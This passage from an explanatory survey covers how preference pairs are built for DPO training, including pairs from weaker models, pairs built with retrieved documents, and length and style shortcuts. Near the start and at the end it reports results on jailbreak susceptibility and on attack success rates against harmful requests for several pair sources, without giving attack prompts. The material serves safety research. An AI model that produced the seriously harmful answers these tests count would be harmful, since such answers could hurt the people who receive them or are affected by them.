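Training on the best small-model pairs matched training on the original data in average score across eleven benchmarks, although GPT-4o rated the chosen answers lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for the original ones. The recipe also worked for OLMo-2-7B, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original pairs. However, the best Qwen pairs also made the Tülu model easier to jailbreak.

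However, Qwen 2.5 3B isn't weaker than the policy on every task. It scored 63.1 percent on MATH while the policy started at 31.2, so the policy's rise to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a better model. The 1.5B pairs are a better test because the model that wrote their chosen responses scored 66.2 percent on GSM8K, well below the policy's 76.0, and training still raised the policy to 79.8. Such cases support the hypothesis well, but the overall average rose by only 2.1 points.

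Labelling by model size, with the larger model's answer always preferred, lost little accuracy. GPT-4o agreed with this rule on 80.5 percent of the best dataset, and training with GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. Huang and Goyal's rule of always preferring Gemma's answer to Mistral's did worse than a reward model's labels, but it agreed with those labels on only about 70 percent of pairs. If GPT-4o and the reward model are right, wrong labels cancel some of the right ones and leave 61 percent of the training signal for the Qwen pairs, compared with 40 percent for Gemma and Mistral. The Qwen models belong to one family, so the labels may be less likely to reward one model's style.

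The two Qwen answers in a pair are not very similar. Geng and colleagues compared their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and found an average similarity of only 0.115, where identical texts score 1. That is surprisingly low for two answers to the same prompt. The original Tülu 3 pairs scored 0.117. In the Qwen data, chosen answers were shorter on average than rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

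### Why the difference can point in the right direction

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning can work in a much simpler system, a classifier that answers yes or no. The classifier has a list of parameters $\theta$ and answers yes to an input $x$ when the product $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is positive. A perfect classifier has parameters $\theta^*$. A classifier's accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between its parameters and $\theta^*$.

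The setup has a student with cosine $\alpha_0$ and two teachers, where the better teacher has cosine $\alpha_c$ and the worse one $\alpha_r$. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers that of the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. Averaged over all inputs, each update moves the student in the direction

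$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The component of this vector along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better. Suppose the student is 80 percent accurate and the teachers are 70 and 60 percent accurate. Their cosines are then 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. Imitating the better teacher would lower the student's cosine from 0.81 towards 0.59, but the difference between the teachers still has a component of 0.28 towards the perfect classifier.

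The difference also contains the teachers' errors, and these can outweigh the useful part. The student starts to improve only if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_\Delta\rangle>0$$

Here $e_0$ is the component of the student's direction perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and $e_\Delta$ is the same component of the difference between the teachers. In the example, the first term is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10. The second term does harm when the teachers' errors point the same way as the student's. Random directions are almost perpendicular when there are many parameters, so this term is usually small. With more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student. Training also has to stop before it moves the student too far towards the teachers' errors.

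The first term shrinks as the student gets better and grows with the gap between the teachers. But the proof for typical teacher pairs treats the teachers' errors as random. Language models are trained on much the same text, so they probably share many mistakes, which would make the second term larger. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO, with no reference model and no gradient weight.

### How large a gap is enough

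To measure the effect of the quality gap, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model always supplied the chosen answer, and GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Both the original Tülu 3 pairs and the best small-model pairs had gaps larger than that, which helps explain why they performed alike.

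Improving the chosen answers also added little once the model writing them was about as capable as the policy. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model improved the policy more than fine-tuning on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model. However, the policy had already been fine-tuned on strong answers, so it may have had less to gain from further fine-tuning.

Training on two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse than it was before. In these datasets, the chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers from a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this fall is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

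### Very wide gaps in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of language models, adopts this approach with a very wide gap between the two models. The preferred answers come from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B. The paper reports scores for its reasoning models before and after this preference training.

| Benchmark | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 |
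| LiveCodeBench, programming | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 |

The models improved most at programming, competition mathematics and chat, but got slightly worse at following exact instructions. Reinforcement learning in the next stage raised their scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, to 88.2 and 89.0. Reinforcement learning also brought larger gains after DPO than directly after fine-tuning, which suggests that the pairs prepared the models for it.

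These scores are some evidence that pairs can still help after fine-tuning on strong answers, which is also the reason *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives for choosing this data. They don't test whether two weak answers are enough, because Qwen 3 32B scored 70.9 on AIME 2025, higher than either Olmo model before DPO.

Instella-MoE reused the Olmo 3 pairs. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through only some of the network. DPO at first made it less accurate, although the same recipe did not do this to an ordinary model. Its developers suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the network's experts, which they had tuned for earlier training stages, when parameters changed faster. With those mechanisms off, DPO improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning, so the pairs probably hadn't caused the loss.

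### What the gap contains in reasoning problems

The average ability of two models is a poor guide to how their answers differ in a particular pair. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, therefore distinguish the gap between the models that write the answers from the gap between the two answers in each pair. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from NVIDIA, on 16,500 mathematics problems.

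The first experiment compared two ways of building pairs. One preferred answers from s1-7B, a small reasoning model, to those from s1-3B, without checking whether either was correct. The other paired two answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, one that a checker had marked correct and one it had marked wrong. DPO gave similar improvements in both cases. Fine-tuning on the s1-7B answers alone made the policy worse, while fine-tuning on the DeepSeek-R1 answers made it better. These results extend the pattern predicted by the delta learning hypothesis to long chains of reasoning.

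Lee, Zhou and colleagues then kept using s1-3B to generate the rejected answers and used increasingly strong models, up to Nemotron-49B, for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores hardly changed, perhaps because the policy was already good at mathematics. Science and programming scores rose steadily, even though the pairs contained only mathematics.

A judge also rated every answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its reasoning, including step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before). The average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected answers grew from 0.96 points with s1-7B as the chosen writer to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B, and the gaps in the other four aspects grew too. Lee, Zhou and colleagues credit these wider gaps for the gains in science and programming. But with the rejected writer fixed, a wider gap always comes with better chosen answers, so this experiment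 can't show which of the two caused the gains.

The next experiment tested how much the correctness of the final answer matters. Nemotron-4B wrote all the answers to one set of 3,500 problems, and Lee, Zhou and colleagues paired them in every combination of correct and incorrect. Before training, the policy scored about 71.1 percent on mathematics. Training it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0 percent, and pairing two incorrect answers gave the worst, 71.9 percent. Even training it to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones raised the score.

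On science questions, the results ranged from 56.63 to 57.26 percent, with slightly higher scores for the two datasets whose rejected answers were incorrect. Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of what the policy learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. This doesn't explain the gain from reversed labels well, because correct answers would usually have better reasoning too. Part of the improvement may come from DPO training on this material, whichever answer is labeled as preferred. The differences are also small enough that repeated runs could change the ranking of the datasets.

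The final experiment used the pairs with the largest judged gaps from a dataset in which s1-32B's answers were preferred to s1-3B's. Training on all 16,500 pairs gave a score of about 60 percent on hard mathematics, and training on subsets of 5,000 gave scores within 0.65 points of that. Even 1,000 pairs raised the policy's score by up to 2.3 points. Step coherence was the most reliable basis for selecting pairs. A small set can thus replace most of the data, but the main results don't include a random subset of the same size, so part of the saving may be possible without selecting pairs by gap.

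### When a pair of models gives the wrong lesson

Choosing two models by size doesn't determine what the stronger one does better. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of answers from several model families, always preferring the larger model's answer. Both models in every family performed worse than Qwen3-8B. DPO on mathematics problems raised Qwen3-8B's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on the family.

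The labels were far from perfect. Only about a fifth of the pairs had one correct and one incorrect final answer. In those pairs, the size rule picked the correct answer about 66 percent of the time on the reasoning problems and 85 to 89 percent of the time on search questions, where models look up information before answering. In the remaining pairs, the final answers were both correct or both incorrect, so they can't show which response is better.

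For the search questions, Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with ORPO, a loss that combines the preference comparison with fine-tuning on the chosen answers, because DPO cut the share of correctly formatted answers from 97 to 83 percent. Training on pairs from different families then led to quite different habits. The next table covers 500 questions from MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. The last column gives the MuSiQue score as F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale of 100.

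| Training pairs | Answers that verify information (%) | Answers that adapt the search (%) | MuSiQue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 23.6 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 4B preferred to 1.7B | 75.9 | 14.7 | 32.8 |
| Search-R1 7B preferred to 3B | 5.3 | 88.9 | 34.7 |

The Search-R1 pairs gave the higher score, but the model trained on them almost stopped verifying what it found. Training on a mix of pairs from all four families gave an average F1 of 52.8 across seven search benchmarks, slightly below the 53.7 from the Search-R1 pairs alone. Sun and colleagues got 58.0 by training a separate small set of added weights on each family's pairs and then merging the sets. This suggests that what the model learned from each family was compatible with the rest, but that learning from all four at once caused interference.

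Pairing stronger and weaker models failed for one family, ZeroSearch. These models learn to search without a real search engine, using another language model that simulates one and makes the results progressively harder to use. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch model's answers to the 3-billion-parameter model's lowered its MuSiQue score by 1.3 F1 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two models had trained against simulators of different difficulty and so had learned different skills, rather than the same skill to different degrees. If so, the difference between their answers would not indicate how to search better.

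They did not test this explanation, and the drop is small. MuSiQue scores varied by about 3 points when they retrained their merged models with different random seeds. But chance is a less likely explanation because they saw a similar failure with SSRL, another method in which models practise searching without a real search engine.

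## How is retrieval used to make pairs?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever finds documents related to the prompt, and a language model then answers with both the prompt and the documents as input.

The quality gap in a pair can come from using a stronger and a weaker model. Retrieval can also create the gap with a single model, which writes better answers when given a relevant document than when given none or a misleading one. Developers also use retrieved documents to check answers that a model has already written.

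### Chosen answers written with documents

The simplest method has four steps:

1. Retrieve documents for a prompt.
2. Have a model answer with the documents in view. This becomes the chosen answer.
3. Have the same model answer without them. This becomes the rejected answer.
4. Attach both answers to the original prompt, without the documents, and train with DPO.

Suppose a user asks when a small town opened its first library. With a page of local history, the model writes "It opened in 1907, in the old corn exchange." Without the page, it guesses "The town's library dates from 1923." The model writes each answer from scratch, so the text distance between them is usually large. The quality gap is also large on average, but nobody checks the individual pairs, so some labels are wrong.

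The main risk comes from the fourth step. The policy could learn the date for this one town, but it could also pick up a general habit of stating exact dates that it hasn't learned. It would then invent a date when asked about another town.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this method with Llama 2 7B on biographies of 500 people for training and 183 for evaluation. It measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and gives the percentage that a reference source supports.

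| Llama 2 7B | Correct claims | Wrong claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no documents | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Before training, documents in the prompt | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned on answers written without documents | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuned on answers written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO on its own answers, ranked by FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
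| DPO, with documents preferred to without | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

Giving the model documents made its answers much more accurate, but training on the resulting pairs made the policy much less accurate. Before training, the model made about 35 claims per biography with documents and 36 without them, so the extra errors didn't come from imitating longer lists of facts. After DPO, it made about 48.

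Lin and colleagues attribute the damage to facts that the model didn't know. Their experiment supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the answers written with documents may also differ in style, and the researchers didn't compare pairs containing familiar facts with pairs containing unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning on the same chosen answers gave a score only about 2 points lower than fine-tuning on the model's ordinary answers, so most of the harm appeared when DPO contrasted the two.

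In CLAIR, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions with APO-zero sharply raised its TriviaQA score, even though the revisions probably contained facts the model didn't know. This is evidence against the risk, but TriviaQA answers are short, so the score wouldn't show whether the model had started adding invented details to long ones. The risk is therefore well supported for long factual texts and less certain elsewhere.

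One remedy is to build pairs from the policy's own answers and use documents only to rank them. Another is to prefer cautious answers. Lin and colleagues cite concurrent work by Kang and colleagues, who teach models to give less detail, or to decline to answer, when a question is unfamiliar.

If the finished model will have access to documents, developers can also leave them in the training prompt. Both answers then need the same prompt, including the one written without documents. As Yan, Liu and Ling show in *RPO* (2025), the DPO derivation otherwise breaks down. If $D$ stands for the documents and only the chosen answer has them in its prompt, the difference between the two rewards is

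$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x,D)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x,D)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{Z(x,D)}{Z(x)}$$

In ordinary DPO, the two rescaling terms are equal, so they cancel. Here they belong to different prompts, so the last term remains, and nobody can compute it.

### Following the document instead of memory

With the document in the prompt, a pair can teach the policy to trust it. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, did this with deliberately false documents, so that an answer from memory would be easy to recognise:

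1. Take one or more linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replace some of the names with others of the same type.
2. Have GPT-4 write a passage containing the true facts, then swap in the false names.
3. Write the chosen answer from the false facts and the rejected answer from the true ones, using the same sentence templates for both.

One of their pairs looks like this, in shortened form:

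- **Prompt:** A passage that makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States, followed by a question about the head of state of Moore's country.
- **Chosen answer:** A short chain of reasoning that ends with Željko Komšić.
- **Rejected answer:** A similar chain that ends with Charles III.

The two responses in each pair share templates, so their wording is similar. The chosen response is much better than the rejected one if the only standard is agreement with the passage, but a judge of factual accuracy would prefer the rejected one.

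Before training, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave the passage's answer 24 to 62 percent of the time on questions that depend on a single false fact. After DPO, they gave it 70 to 92 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone never added more than 2 percentage points. Bi and colleagues conclude that comparing answers provides a stronger training signal than imitating the chosen ones. But fine-tuning changed almost nothing on any of their measures, so it may also have been too light for a fair comparison.

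Rewarding false answers could make a model less truthful. Bi and colleagues checked this with TruthfulQA, without any passage in the prompt. Two of the models barely changed, while Llama 2 and Mistral lost up to about 2 points. The models apparently learned to answer from the passage more than they learned its contents as fact, so they would also follow a bad search result. The researchers did not test them extensively with ordinary retrieval.

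### Wrong answers from misleading documents

Retrievers often return off-topic or wrong documents, which a model should not follow. Developers can use these documents to produce plausible rejected answers. In *KnowPO*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) first recorded the model's answer from memory, such as "Joe Biden" when asked who the Democratic candidate is in the 2024 US presidential election. They then built prompts with four documents, one or none of which contained an answer to the question, and had GPT-4 pick a wrong but reasonable answer from the text.

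| Documents in the prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Fault in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| News that Biden has withdrawn and Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee | Kamala Harris | Mark Kelly, a possible running mate | Takes the wrong name from the documents |
| The same news | Kamala Harris | Joe Biden | Ignores the documents |
| An article on the 1968 election | Joe Biden | Hubert Humphrey, the nominee in 1968 | Uses an irrelevant document |

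The two answers differ only in the name and a short introductory phrase, so the text distance is small. The quality gap depends on what the prompt contains. In the last row, the chosen answer is out of date, but it matches the model's memory, and nothing in the documents corrects it. The label trains the model to ignore an irrelevant article, whether or not the model's memory is right.

At first the answers from memory tended to be longer than those from the documents, so the model learned to favour the longer kind of answer and relied on memory more often. Baichuan2-7B-Chat followed a relevant document 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent after fine-tuning without DPO. When Zhang and colleagues put all the answers into standard formats of similar length, the figure after DPO rose to 80.6 percent. They also used about equal numbers of pairs that penalize ignoring a useful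 document and pairs that penalize using a useless one, because too many of either kind biased the model toward the behaviour those pairs rewarded.

How much DPO added to fine-tuning varied. Fine-tuning raised how often Llama2-13B-Chat followed a relevant document from 52.7 to 76.0 percent, and adding DPO raised it only to 76.1 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the conflicting facts from the training documents. Without documents, the two models gave the conflicting answer to only 4.7 and 4.3 percent of the questions. This fits the TruthfulQA result. When the prompt supplies a fact, the policy can learn to take it from there largely without memorising it.

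Yan and colleagues use real search results to mislead the model, so they don't have to write false answers. The model answers each question with and without the retrieved documents, and they keep the question only if exactly one answer is correct. The correct answer becomes the chosen one, so the pairs teach the model to use documents that help and ignore those that mislead it. They fine-tune the model on these kinds of questions, then collect new pairs from the fine-tuned model and train it on them.

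They argue that ordinary DPO is poorly suited to these pairs, because an answer written without documents can be very improbable once documents are in the prompt. Suppose the documents are misleading, and before training the correct answer has a log-probability of −30 while the wrong one has −5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 1.4 requires the correct answer to gain 14 units on the wrong one, which still leaves it 11 units behind. Their proof that DPO can fail in this way assumes that training changes each probability only slightly. The DPO loss sets no such limit, so this failure is possible but not inevitable.

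Their own loss, RPO, adds a term for the documents to the DPO margin:

$$m_{\mathrm{RPO}}=m\pm\frac{\beta}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(D\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D\mid x)}$$

Here $|D|$ is the length of the documents. The sign is positive when the answer based on the documents is correct and negative when the answer from memory is correct. Training therefore makes useful documents more probable given the question, and misleading documents less probable. The next table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on three sets of factual questions, and on PopQA again with only incorrect documents.

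| Training | PopQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | TriviaQA (%) | PopQA, incorrect documents only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 19.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 19.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 23.5 |

Ordinary DPO did better on PopQA and Natural Questions than the argument implies, but it did not help when every retrieved document was wrong. RPO did help in that case, though the model still answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly.

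Other recent methods change what the prompt contains. *Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection* (2025) puts a correct and an incorrect answer into the prompt, each with an explanation, and trains the policy with DPO to choose between them. *Stable-RAG* (2026) uses DPO to reduce errors that depend on the order of the retrieved documents.

### Ranking answers by checking their claims

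Documents can also supply the label without influencing the text. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built pairs as follows:

1. Sample several answers to a prompt, without documents.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims.
3. Have a small model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, compare each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article.
4. Score the answer by its share of supported claims.
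5. Pair every answer with every other, prefer the one with the higher score, and drop ties.

For a biography of Yo-Yo Ma, an answer that says he was born in Paris and plays the cello would rank above one that says he was born in Paris and plays the flute. Separate samples from one model usually differ in many words, so the text distance is moderate to large. Because this method uses every pair, not just the best and worst answers, the quality gaps range from large to very small.

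Llama 1 7B wrote ten biographies for each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. Tian and colleagues also tried a version without Wikipedia. This version turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it 20 times, and scores the claim by the share of the most common answer. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, wrong | Medical, correct | Medical, wrong |
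|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, claims scored by the model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Much of the reduction in errors was possible without retrieval, but only the version that used Wikipedia also added correct claims. Because FActScore both ranked the pairs and measured the result, human raters checked Llama 1's answers. They found that accuracy had risen from 58 to 85 percent on biographies and from 66 to 84 percent on medical questions. The gain is therefore real, although training and testing used the same narrow kinds of prompts. The answers also became less conversational, perhaps because plain sentences leave less room for unsupported claims.

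Lin and colleagues applied the idea to general instructions with Llama 2 70B. The model sorted prompts into those that need a factual answer and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. The researchers made pairs ranked by evidence only for the factual prompts. They discarded any pair whose answers differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale for following instructions, which limits a difference unrelated to factual accuracy. They combined the remaining pairs with general ones that the model had judged itself.

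| Training of Llama 2 70B | AlpacaEval win rate over the general-pairs model (%) | Biographies, correct claims | Biographies, wrong claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 27.1 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| Then DPO on general pairs | 50.0 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| Then DPO on factual pairs instead | 40.8 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1 |
| Then DPO on both kinds | 51.7 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9 |
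| Fine-tuned partly on its own answers, then DPO on both | 51.2 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |

General pairs made the model more helpful but added errors, because it rated long, detailed answers more highly. Factual pairs alone reduced errors and made the model more helpful than fine-tuning had, though less helpful than general pairs did. For the last row, Lin and colleagues went back to the fine-tuning stage and replaced the human answers to factual prompts with answers from the pretrained model. This removed some of the unfamiliar facts before DPO began. The final model made fewer errors than the one trained on general pairs and was no less helpful.

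A score for the whole answer still doesn't show which claims are wrong. An answer with eight correct claims and two wrong ones can be chosen, and DPO then trains the model to favour all ten. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels every sentence and trains only on the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. The checker can also be wrong, so *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several automatic measures to choose between summaries.

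### Varying the closeness of the answers

The length experiment in KnowPO removed one difference in form while keeping the competing facts. Lin and colleagues varied the quality gap instead. They first paired only the best- and worst-supported of four answers to each factual prompt, which gave 3,315 pairs. They then used every combination whose shares of correct claims differed by at least 0.2, which gave 5,126 pairs, some with smaller gaps. FActScore hardly changed (44.9 versus 45.0), while the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.7 to 50.7 percent. Adding pairs with smaller gaps therefore did little harm and brought little benefit.

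*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct control over closeness, in a related setup where the prompt includes the source text and no retrieval is necessary. It trains models to describe tables and summarise documents faithfully. The chosen answer is the dataset's reference text. Two models generate the rejected answer together, one token at a time. One is trained on the task and receives the source, while the other is the original pretrained model and receives only the words generated so far. A setting $\alpha$ gives the probability that the next token comes from the second model.

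Suppose a patient's record lists pneumonia and treatment with antibiotics. The chosen answer says that the patient received antibiotics. A rejected answer might say amoxicillin, which is a likely treatment but isn't in the record. At $\alpha=0$, the rejected answer may contain no error, and at $\alpha=1$ it has nothing to do with the record. Duong and colleagues want a value in between, so that the rejected answer is unfaithful but still close to the chosen one. They report that training is sensitive to this value. Across six datasets, their method improved automatic measures of faithfulness by up to 14 percent over earlier methods. But raising $\alpha$ tends to increase both the text distance and the quality gap, so varying it can't separate their effects.

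## When does a pair teach style instead of substance?

The label doesn't show which difference between two answers matters, so DPO can lower its loss through any feature that separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. If the chosen answers in a dataset are more accurate but also longer, the policy can reduce the loss just by learning to write longer answers. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

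Neural networks often learn the easiest feature first, even when another feature predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studied this with artificial data in which two features varied in how well they predicted the label and how easily a network could extract them. Both properties affected which feature the networks used. The study used ordinary classification, not DPO, but the DPO loss also rewards a model for sorting answers into two classes, so models trained with DPO are likely to favor easy features too.

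### How length alone lowers the loss

In this pair, the chosen answer is both more accurate and longer:

- **Prompt:** Why does the Moon have phases?
- **Chosen answer:** The Sun lights half of the Moon, and we see more or less of that half as the Moon orbits Earth. At new moon, the lit half faces away from us.
- **Rejected answer:** Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon.

Suppose the reference model ends its answer after one sentence half the time, and training changes only how often this happens. As the policy stops there less often, the rejected answer, which ends after one sentence, becomes less probable, and the chosen answer, which continues, becomes more probable. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$.

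| Chance of ending after one sentence | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10% | +0.59 | −1.61 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 1% | +0.68 | −3.91 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | +0.69 | −6.21 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The loss has fallen by about 40 percent, but the policy is as likely as before to give Earth's shadow as the cause. The only change is that it now continues writing after that claim.

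Learning the astronomy would also lower the loss, but it would help with few other prompts. Learning to write longer answers lowers the loss on every pair whose chosen answer is longer, so the updates for length add up across the dataset. Learning length can also reduce what the model learns from the rest of a pair. If it raises the pair's margin from 0 to 3, the gradient weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, a tenth of its original value.

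### When the writer gives away the label

Formatting and stock phrases can work in the same way, especially if one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single habit predicts the label. Let $p_c$ be the share of the first model's answers that have some feature, such as a bulleted list, and $p_r$ the share of the second model's. Guessing the label from this feature alone gives the right answer with probability

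$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If one model uses lists in 80 percent of its answers and the other in 30 percent, guessing the label from lists alone is right 75 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. A habit can also predict the label within each subject even when both models show it equally often overall, for instance if the first model uses more lists than the second in mathematics but fewer in programming.

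Using a judge to choose the preferred answer weakens the connection between style and preference. Suppose one model uses lists in 80 percent of its answers and another in 30 percent, and a judge that ignores lists prefers the first model's answer in 70 percent of pairs. Then 65 percent of chosen answers and 45 percent of rejected ones contain a list, and using lists to guess which answer was chosen is right only 60 percent of the time. This may partly explain why Huang and Goyal got worse results from fixed preferences than from a reward model's labels on the same texts.

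To test the effect in training, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They regenerated all the answers with one pair of models at a time and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. The chosen answer was longer in 55 percent of pairs in the original data, 82 percent with Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, and 87 percent with Gemma 2 27B and 9B.

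Chosen and rejected answers from two OLMo 2 models had almost no difference in length, but their formatting still differed. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only features such as bold text and hash marks had an AUROC of 83 percent, meaning an 83 percent chance of ranking a random chosen answer above a random rejected one. For another pair of models, the AUROC was 100 percent.

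Training OLMo 2 1B on the original data raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on pairs from two models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Yet across the policies tested, accuracy at separating chosen from rejected answers during training was about 27 percent higher with the two-model data, so learning to recognise the preferred answer did not improve performance on the tasks.

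This pattern fits shortcut learning but doesn't prove it. The original data had different writers as well as a judge, and Curci and colleagues didn't retrain with the stylistic differences removed. Their result also conflicts with that of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs from two small Qwen models performed as well as the Tülu 3 data. *Olmo 3* reports gains from pairing Qwen 3 32B with 0.6B, one of the pairings that did poorly for Curci and colleagues. The experiments used different prompts and policies, and either could explain the conflict.

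### Safety training with a stronger model's answers

The clearest sign of harm comes from safety training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned each one on 100,000 examples, half general and half about safety. They then ran three passes of DPO on 10,000 prompts, with $\beta$ at 0.1, and varied only where the pairs came from:

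- **The policy's own answers.** The policy writes several answers, and a reward model picks the best and the worst.
- **A pool of models.** Either the six small models or those six plus GPT-4o and four larger models write the answers, and a reward model again picks the best and the worst.
- **A direct pairing.** The chosen answer comes from GPT-4o, from a larger model in the policy's family or from the original dataset. The policy writes the rejected answer.

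With general prompts from UltraFeedback, the choice changed the average score on five benchmarks by at most 2 points for any policy. Some individual benchmark scores changed more. For one Mistral model, preferring GPT-4o's answers gave a TruthfulQA score 11 points higher and an MMLU score 6 points lower than training on its own answers.

The results were very different with safety prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The next table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that led to a seriously harmful answer, meaning one that GPT-4o rated 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. A lower rate means a safer model.

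| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o preferred to the policy | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger model preferred to the policy | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Dataset's chosen answer preferred to the policy | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| Pool of six models, ranked | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
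| Pool of eleven models, ranked | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Dataset's human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Policy's own answers, ranked | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

The policy's own ranked answers gave the lowest rate for all six models, averaging 14 percent. The two pools averaged 28 and 22 percent, and the direct pairings averaged between 54 and 57 percent. The ranking was similar when Wang, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

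### Near-zero loss and easily separated answers

The training curves suggest what went wrong. The DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, but stayed fairly high and fell slowly when the policy wrote them.

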